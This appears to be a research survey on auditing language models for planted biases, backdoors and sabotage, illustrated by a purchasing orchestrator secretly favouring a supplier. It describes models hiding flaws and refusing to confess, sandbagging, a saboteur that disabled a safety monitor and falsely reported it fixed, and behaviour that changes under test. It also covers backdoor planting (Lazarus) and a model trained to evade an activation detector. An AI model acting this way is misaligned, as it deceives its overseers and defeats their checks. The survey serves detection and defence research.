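A single game provides little evidence about other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours range from flattering every user to slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

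| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one unusual way of prompting, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and forced opening words, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and getting the model to write the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
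| Chat and getting the model to continue raw text, with the helper | 58.0% |

The unusual prompts helped only when a second model wrote them. On its own, the investigator didn't try raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The Petri transcripts made the investigator somewhat less effective, because it used its questions to pursue ideas from them and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

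One of the 14 behaviours, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, works much like a backdoor. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it. But when the investigator got the models to write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor might be able to learn an orchestrator's trigger the same way if it is something a user could write, but probably not if it depends on the state of the harness.

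Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Most of the gains in the table came from models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The hardest models to audit were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. The investigator succeeded with these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A purchasing orchestrator that learned to favour Birch from past orders would also have learned from examples, so the lower rates seem the better guide to its case.

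Even these rates are generous, since the investigator had ten guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

### Biases that a model can put into words

An auditor who asks a model about its flaws assumes that the model can describe them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a way to make confessions more likely. They collected answers to ordinary chat questions from 14 of the AuditBench models and used them to train fresh copies of the original Llama model, called students. The students picked up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. Under the most direct questioning, the AuditBench models confessed in 22% of answers on average and the students in 65%, using each student's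 best checkpoint.

This could suit an orchestrator fine-tuned from an open model, because the auditor can obtain the original. The method worked much less well when the student was a smaller Llama model with a different starting point. It also depends on the model being able to describe its behaviour, and all 14 models were trained on documents about theirs. Models that learn from example conversations rarely describe their behaviour when asked, even before anyone trains them to hide it. An orchestrator that absorbed a preference from old orders may therefore be unable to report it.

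Confessions can also be false. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no hidden behaviour. Its student falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of answers for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but the rate reached 16.5% for the other two. When pressed to name a goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

The audits closest to the Birch case concern medical decisions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models. It began with ten biased answers, far more help than an operator would have, and could then question the model.

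The agent recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When it had no access to a model's internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the patient's group in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on how to explain it, so some models gave the biased answer without mentioning its cause. A slanted brief could be just as uninformative, because the orchestrator can ask for a three-year comparison without writing that this favours Birch.

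### Missed saboteurs and false alarms

An audit that flags every model is no use to an operator, so some auditing games include clean models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three performed normally, but the team that built them could add harmless oddities as decoys, such as overusing double negatives.

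The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and flagging all three clean ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Training on just one example of a correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some clean models, so it was less reliable for detection than for repair. A preference between Alder and Birch has no single correct answer to train on.

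Auditors did much better against models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. For example, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it was fixed. Their scores on ordinary capability benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of two clean versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and he classified all of them correctly.

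Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but its averages and overall summary hid the few incriminating ones. The researcher found these by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. That method works for rare, flagrant acts but not for a small, constant bias, which only the average reveals.

### A hidden loyalty to one politician

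Lamerton and Roger studied a narrow, well-hidden flaw. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve the interests of one politician, called A in their paper. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit A if acted on, the models encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

The training data also contained conversations in which the model should refuse, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the politician was someone else. These examples made the loyalty more selective. In new conversations with an extreme user and the chosen politician, it appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of those about another politician. For a 7B model trained without the refusals, these rates were 22% and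 19%, respectively.

The auditors used five fixed techniques: direct questions, two ways of forcing the start of the answer, raw text continuation, and having the model write the user's messages. They also ran Petri. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with five levels of prior knowledge.

| What the auditor knows | Detection with the fixed techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Scores close to the original model's |
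| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Close to the original's |
| 3. Level 2, and the situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | Close to the original's |
| 4. Level 2, and the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and size | Close to the original's |
| 5. Both the situation and the name | Not comparable, since the auditor already has the answer | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

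Direct questioning did best at level 4, with detection rates of 10%, 17% and 10% for the three sizes. Across all five techniques, the auditors detected the loyalty in about 5% of attempts at this level. Knowing the situation but not the name didn't help the auditors.

Even the results at level 5 are hard to interpret. The original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations, compared with 40% for the modified version. Small models often go along with an extreme user. To separate loyalty from general compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit on the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place. The fixed techniques produced loyal answers for A in 18% of attempts and for the others in 4% to 8%.

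Lamerton and Roger point out that a general chatbot has too many plausible beneficiaries and situations for an auditor to test every combination. A purchasing orchestrator has far fewer possible beneficiaries, so if there are three suppliers, an auditor can test all three.

The near-zero detection rates are uncertain, partly because the samples were small. Each combination of model, technique and level had only 30 answers, from ten prompts, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true detection rate of almost 10%. Petri ran only 20 conversations per combination. The loyalty also appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in ones that resembled the training data, so the auditors sometimes failed because the model didn't display it. An attacker with better data could make the loyalty more consistent, which would make it more dangerous but might also give auditors more chances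 to observe it.

### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on a mix of ordinary and poisoned conversations, with poisoned shares of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations where it was meant to appear. The fixed techniques detected it in at most 3.3% of attempts, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

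| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

At the lowest share, a person would have needed to read only three flagged conversations to find one in which an assistant encourages political violence. That should be enough to start an investigation, but the result depends on a single conversation. A random sample of 100 would contain about three poisoned conversations on average, and none about 4% of the time.

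The bigger limitation is that these conversations were blatant. An old purchase order that chose Birch looks like any other, so a reader who rated orders one by one would have no reason to give it a 5. Auditors would have to count instead. They could check whether Birch won too many of the past purchases in which two suppliers were about equally good. This would probably catch crude slanting of the final choices, but not examples that slant only the briefs, unless the auditors also compared the briefs. Other researchers have shown that a model can pick up traits even from data that look innocuous.

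Operators also can't review data they don't receive. A company that commissions a fine-tune can ask for all of the data, but one that downloads a finished checkpoint may get none.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being audited and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It may appear in the model's written reasoning or be detectable only in the model's internal activity.

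Developers now discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in their system cards, which report on a model's tests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model verbalises this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates as significant and adds that the model doesn't always verbalise its awareness. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has more precise figures, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an analysis of internal activity indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, so readers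 can't tell how much to discount the audit.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

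OpenAI uses the broader term metagaming for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI counts a model as metagaming if it follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even outside a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

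This matters less when someone has trained a bias into the orchestrator. An orchestrator with a standing preference for Birch favours it whether or not the purchase is real, so the auditor can measure the preference in a test. A backdoor doesn't require evaluation awareness either, but the auditor will miss it if the tests don't contain its trigger.

There are exceptions. Someone could train an orchestrator to be even-handed whenever it recognises a test, and an orchestrator might write more careful briefs under test even without that training. Using real purchase records instead of invented ones would reduce this risk but probably not remove it.

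### What an audit of briefs would measure

In these games, auditors mostly examine what a model says or does itself. No known published audit scores the briefs an orchestrator writes for other models, so the low detection rates can't be applied directly to a modified orchestrator. It might answer every question about suppliers fairly and still give the cost sub-agent a three-year comparison period, which a chat audit would miss. But its briefs are written down, so an auditor can read them without getting the model to confess.

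Task records can be hard to audit. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), one researcher produced honest and sabotaged runs of projects on ten research questions. Auditors examined one run at a time without knowing whether it was sabotaged, and, as the title indicates, they struggled. Auditors of an orchestrator could at least repeat each task and use a clean reference.

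They would record the details of each brief, such as its comparison period, as well as which questions no sub-agent received and which reports the orchestrator returned for more work. They could then create a second version of a task, identical except that the suppliers' names are swapped. In the first version, Birch has the low purchase price and Alder has the low upkeep. An even-handed orchestrator should choose a three-year period about equally often in both versions. One that favours Birch would tend to choose three years in the first version and five in the second.

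This test is the counterpart of Lamerton and Roger's substitute politicians. The auditor doesn't need to suspect Birch in advance, because the test can swap the names of any two suppliers. It would miss a bias towards a type of supplier, such as those with low purchase prices, because swapping names doesn't change the other details in the files. The auditor would have to vary the prices and other features separately to find that bias.

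To make this a proper auditing game, the auditors would receive slanted and clean orchestrators without labels. Some of the clean ones should have odd habits, because decoys badly misled Taylor and colleagues' auditors. The researchers could then report the share of slanted orchestrators that the auditors identify and the share of clean ones that they wrongly flag, first for auditors who know nothing about the bias and then for auditors who know that it concerns a supplier.

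## Tests that inspect weights and activations

The auditors in these games mostly learned about a model by talking to it. An auditor with the checkpoint file can also use checks that don't depend on the model's answers being true, either by inspecting the weights or by running the model and recording its activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it processes text.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results of a programme on this problem that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. Statistical analysis of weights was fast. It worked best on small models when analysts had a set of reference models, and was much weaker on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Neither approach solved the problem for large language models,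 the focus of most newer work.

### Comparing a checkpoint with a clean one

If a clean copy of the model is available, the simplest test is to subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Large changes to a few weights will stand out. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.78 billion parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original had the same most likely next token at every position tested, but the difference between their weights contained a large outlier.

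Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to judge this way because it changes most of the weights a little, and a measure like the SilentCall weight audit shows only how much they have changed.

Comparing activations can tell an auditor more. The auditor gives both models the same text x and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

$$\Delta h(x)=h_{\text{suspect}}(x)-h_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

The result is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each layer, which is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe such lists as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of using one on a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor that made it write insecure database code. One autoencoder received both models' activations side by side, and the other received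 only the differences.

The best feature from the differences responded only to prompts that contained the trigger. The side-by-side version had almost no useful feature in most of the tests. Kumar scored each feature by combining precision (the share of its responses that were to triggered prompts), recall (the share of triggered prompts it responded to) and the false-positive rate:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false-positive rate})$$

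The best feature scored 0.40, the maximum possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples had the trigger, so even a perfect feature could reach a recall of only 0.25.

A bigger problem for an operator is that Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against prompts already labelled as triggered or not. Without those labels, the operator would have no obvious reason to prefer any feature over the others.

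### Finding where two models disagree

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for labels. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but it has no chance to learn a backdoor whose trigger never comes up. They then run both models on a new set of prompts and add up the disagreement across all layers:

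$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert$$

A high score means the suspect is doing something on prompt x that the copy couldn't learn from ordinary text. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a common theme.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on a model with a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter scored highest, even though merely mentioning the books doesn't set off the backdoor. This is very useful to auditors, because their prompts only have to be close to the trigger. The method also gave high scores to the triggers of all seven other backdoored models.

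They then trained the Harry Potter model to evade the test by keeping its activations close to the public model's. In the version that best evaded the test, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have activated it. They tried this on one backdoor, so other attackers might find a better compromise between evading the test and keeping the backdoor working.

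The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a public model from a different family, the triggers still stood out, but the ten highest-scoring groups contained few or no relevant ones. The researchers had deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers. An auditor of a purchasing orchestrator could not be sure that the test prompts included any close enough to a trigger.

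### Recovering a trigger without a clean model

Often no clean reference model is available, for example when a company downloads a merged checkpoint of uncertain origin. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for this situation, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs only the suspect model's files and relies on models memorising some of their training data, including the poisoned examples.

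The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, with the trigger included. The scanner then looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger. It places the candidate x in front of some ordinary prompts p and calculates an average score:

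$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts of the score. The first part is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the candidate makes the output much more predictable, and the third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. A real trigger tends to have all three effects. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

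The test detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It didn't flag any of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the cases it missed, the trigger either hadn't appeared among the recurring pieces of text or hadn't made the top ten.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single word-piece from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

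According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the method requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final check for insecure code used a program that finds security flaws. Checking a purchasing orchestrator would require a program that recognises a slanted brief, and whoever wrote it would already need to know most of what the scan was meant to find out. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

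Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's basic idea on their Harry Potter model by having the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. This wasn't a full test of the scanner, since they used a simpler sampling method and only one model. But their backdoor had no fixed trigger phrase for the model to memorise, and a trigger such as "a large contract with a hurried buyer" wouldn't have one either.

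Their own score ranked that one text second of the 512, so the two methods might work well together. The scanner's approach would supply the candidates, and comparing activations would pick out the suspicious ones.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out which situation triggers it. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

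### Lazarus

The scanner depends on memorised training examples, but an attacker can also edit the weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up a layer. When the trigger appears, the model issues a short command that the attacker chose.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. On recorded conversations, the edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered cases. When the model wrote its own text, the rate was about the same, and the command appeared without the trigger in at most 0.14% of cases.

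The ordinary benchmark results come from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on which the attack was less reliable. The first two columns show the average share of correct answers on a mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 41 of 88 |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 37 of 88 |
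| Edited, trigger in later text | 60.4% | 65.8% | 37 of 88 |

A loss of four tasks in 88 could easily be chance, so an operator would have little reason to reject either edited model.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the core of the attack by itself in February 2026. The skill needed to tamper with weights may therefore be falling quickly. But Lazarus produces one fixed piece of text, and a longer text needs more edited neurons. Lazarus would therefore be a poor way to make an orchestrator favour Birch in thousands of differently worded briefs.

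Zeng and colleagues also looked for ways to detect the edits without a clean reference. They first gave 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time, to two AI auditors with a two-hour limit.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints judged edited | Edited checkpoints judged clean | Clean checkpoints judged edited | Clean checkpoints judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
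| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 47 | 2 | 96 |

The remaining audits reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it never classified any checkpoint as clean. Claude cleared most of the clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 edited ones, so its clearance is weak evidence that a checkpoint is unedited.

The researchers then built an automatic detector from the auditors' methods and their own knowledge of the attack. It looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusually large or small, or point in suspicious directions. On checkpoints held back for testing, it flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited checkpoints were variants of one attack on the same three models, and the detector had trained on others from that group. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a different kind of edit.

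### What a flag is worth

A detection rate of 91.4% sounds as if most flags would be genuine. Whether they are depends on how many checkpoints someone has edited, and nobody knows that number. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really an edited one is then:

$$\frac{0.914\times0.001}{0.914\times0.001+0.097\times0.999}\approx0.0093$$

In a collection of 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of them edited, the detector would flag about 91 of the edited ones and about 9,700 clean ones. If a model hub removed every flagged checkpoint, only about 1 in 107 of those removed would be edited, and the rest would be honest people's work.

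The same detector is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If the chance of an edit is 1 in 10, perhaps because an unknown person replaced the file overnight, about half of the flagged checkpoints will have been edited. In the collection with 1 edited checkpoint in 1,000, a clean result would lower the chance that a checkpoint was edited to about 1 in 10,500, as long as the attacker had used Lazarus.

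For half of the flags in the large collection to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show that a detector was that good, researchers would need to test roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues tested 31, so the true rate behind their 9.7% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged only 1 of 103 clean checkpoints, and at that rate about 1 flag in 14 would be genuine. A hub could run the cheap detector on everything and send the flagged checkpoints to the AI auditor. This would work less well if both tests flagged checkpoints for the same harmless oddities, which is quite possible because the detector uses some of the auditors' methods.

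Some scanners have the opposite problem and never classify a model as clean. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored checkpoints "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all 17 clean ones, "suspicious". An operator could use it to prioritize investigations, but not to decide which models are safe to install.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe is the simplest way to read activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

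$$\text{score}(x)=w\cdot h(x)$$

The researcher derives the list of multipliers, w, from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as opposite answers to the same question. The multipliers describe the direction in which the activations of the paired texts differ. The higher a text's score, the further its activations lie along that direction.

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to Matsuoka, the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The probes worked even when the pairs were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

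This result was striking because the auditor could build the probe without knowing the trigger. But a probe detects something only when the model is about to misbehave, so the trigger would still have to appear in a pre-launch test. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model. Even then, false alarms would be a problem if the trigger were rare. If a probe caught 99% of triggered cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and the trigger appeared once in 10,000 tasks, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

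The main objection is that backdoors inserted by researchers may be unusually easy to detect. Training a model to behave in two sharply different ways may create an equally sharp difference in its activations, while a preference that grew out of ordinary training might not. Matsuoka adds that the signal might disappear in a different type of model, or if an attacker trained the backdoor to evade a known probe. Haselhorst and colleagues have the same worry about their own backdoors.

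Later work on other models gives some support to both sides. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with harmless triggers that make them switch from English to French or German. Some sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers and used them to choose those features. The paper also cites an analysis of the French trigger in which the signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language don't detect. An auditor who probed those layers for French could therefore have missed the backdoor, even though its only effect is to make the model produce French.

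An operator who finds the trigger's signal may still be unable to remove the backdoor. Many of the features that detected the trigger had little effect when Antoun and colleagues switched them off, and the model still changed language. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change, at least for French.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from training data in which a reader would find nothing wrong, an effect discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. A company therefore can't make sure that its data is clean just by reading it, so inspecting the finished model matters more.

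In the standard experiment, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of random numbers. A second copy of the model, without the instruction, trains on those lists and becomes more likely to say "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. One explanation is that a text has many places where several continuations are about equally good, and the first model's preference slightly affects which one it picks. The preference can't be detected from any single choice, but its effects add up over thousands of them.

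Instructions alone do not reliably produce the effect. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried them on four models, and they worked clearly on only one. Adding a fixed vector to the first model's activations while it generated the numbers had a stronger effect. Animal preferences then passed to the second model in all four cases. Whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans" also passed, to a lesser degree. The second model seldom stated these outright, but it assigned them a higher probability than before.

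The researchers had removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, so a careful person could read all 10,000 examples and find nothing to object to. The review of training data that worked on conversations about political violence would fail here. Counting how often Birch won would also fail, because the data needn't mention suppliers.

Developers often train one model on another's output. A company might train a new orchestrator on thousands of briefs that its old one wrote, after removing every brief about packaging machines. If the old orchestrator favoured Birch, the new one might still inherit some of that preference from briefs about office chairs. Nobody has shown that this happens with briefs, and it seems less likely for a weak preference than for one that researchers deliberately made strong.

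Morgulis and Hewitt also found a better way to examine the data than reading it. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector to make the model reproduce the lists of numbers. The vector they recovered was very similar to the one they had added. When they applied it to the model and asked neutral questions, the answers revealed the hidden preference. A company could try the same method on its own training data, though it might work less well for a bias that doesn't correspond to a single vector.

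### Looking for a bias that has no trigger

Most of these methods rely on a difference between normal and triggered behaviour. A purchasing orchestrator that learned from old orders to favour Birch has no such difference, and its bias may be spread thinly over billions of weights.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Prospects for a constant lean towards Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The original model and a harmless fine-tune | Might show an unusual change, but not what it does |
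| Comparing activations | The same | Probably the best |
| Training a copy to match | A clean, related model | Poor, because the copy learns the lean too |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Only the suspect's files | None, because there is no trigger |
| Looking for odd neurons | Only the suspect's files | Poor, because no few neurons stand out |
| Linear probes | Examples that show the lean | Fair, but only if the auditor already suspects it |

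Haselhorst and colleagues say their method does not cover behaviour without a narrow condition. Their results also suggest that traits from ordinary training are harder to detect. When they examined two released Chinese models for unusual handling of politically sensitive topics, the signal was weaker than for any of the planted backdoors, and in one model it was barely present. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the behaviour. Reese and colleagues had a similar difficulty with what they call natural trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning misleading shortcuts from honest data.

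Work on subliminal learning gives the best reason to expect more from comparing activations. The second model acquired its love of owls, a standing bias, through fine-tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt compared that model's activations on a variety of prompts before and after the training. On average, the activations had shifted in the direction of the vector that carried the preference, mostly in the layers where the researchers had added that vector. So a constant preference can leave a trace that an auditor could measure without any trigger.

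But Morgulis and Hewitt knew which direction to check. In a fine-tuned orchestrator, the average shift would also include everything else the model learned in training, such as the company's product names and the layout of its briefs. Using a harmless fine-tune as the reference would remove much of this, but a preference for Birch might still be a small part of the remaining difference.

A simpler use of the weights is to read the probability the model gives each possible next word. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% by counting choices takes about 4,350 tasks for each checkpoint, mostly because each choice is a single yes or no. Reading the probability of "Birch" directly from both checkpoints on the same tasks removes much of that noise. If the difference between the two averages three percentage points, with a standard deviation of ten points across tasks, about 90 tasks would be enough.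 The auditor could make the same comparison for "three years" against "five years" in the brief to the cost sub-agent.

This works only if the auditor can identify the point where the decision happens. Many orchestrators reason at length before they write a brief, and they may make the decision during that reasoning, before they reach the word "three". The auditor would then have to sample many lines of reasoning for each task, which would reduce the saving.

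None of these studies tested whether an auditor with only the weights and a clean reference can find a small preference that came from ordinary fine-tuning. Auditing a series of orchestrators that choose Birch in 50%, 53%, 60% and 80% of equal cases would show how small the preference can get before auditors confuse it with the harmless habits that any fine-tuning produces.

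## Checks on the running team

A preference too small to find in the weights may still show in the team's work. For each task, a purchasing team in daily use leaves a record of the buyer's request, the briefs, the documents each sub-agent received, the reports and the recommendation. If a backdoor has ever been active, the record includes the task that activated it, so the operator can replay that task without having to guess the trigger, as they would when writing a test set.

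A replay works only if the harness logged enough. Matsuoka recommends recording model versions, prompts, tool definitions, proposed actions and results in storage that the model can't reach. For an orchestrator, the log should also include the date, the contents of memory and the list of available sub-agents, because a trigger can depend on any of these.

### Replaying the same tasks

The most direct check is to give past tasks to a clean reference orchestrator. The sub-agents keep the same checkpoints and tools, and both orchestrators get the documents and prices from the day of the purchase. The operator then compares the two orchestrators' briefs, choices of sub-agents and winning suppliers. Wu and colleagues, who compared biased teams with clean ones in much the same way, recommend measuring bias against a clean baseline before launching any high-stakes screening system.

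Using the same tasks for both orchestrators also saves a lot of runs. With two independent groups, detecting a shift towards Birch from 50% to 53% took about 4,350 tasks in each. In a paired replay, only the tasks on which the orchestrators disagree reveal anything about the bias. Suppose they disagree on 10% of tasks: on 6.5% only the modified orchestrator picks Birch, and on 3.5% only the reference does. With the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, the number of pairs is:

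$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here d is the share of tasks with a disagreement (0.10) and δ is the net shift towards Birch (0.03). The result is about 870 pairs, or 1,740 runs instead of 8,700. The operator would expect about 57 disagreements in Birch's favour and 30 against. Without a bias, a split that uneven would occur about once in 200 replays.

The saving depends heavily on how often the two orchestrators disagree.

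| Tasks with a disagreement | Pairs needed to detect a net shift of 3 points |
|---|---|
| 3%, all in Birch's favour | 260 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 50% | 4,350 |

In the last row the two orchestrators' choices are unrelated and pairing saves nothing, so the operator has to keep random variation low. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can still give different outputs because the load on a server changes how it processes requests together. The operator can start by replaying the clean reference against itself. If its choices differ between runs on 8% of tasks, most of the 10% is probably noise, and averaging several runs of each task would reduce it.

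The reference also has to be trustworthy and about as capable as the suspect. If the bias was already in the original release, both orchestrators have it and the replay won't reveal it. A weaker reference would write worse briefs and make different choices for reasons unrelated to tampering. An operator who rents the orchestrator may have neither a harmless fine-tune nor the original release to use, and a rival vendor's model would probably make different choices from the suspect too often to be much use.

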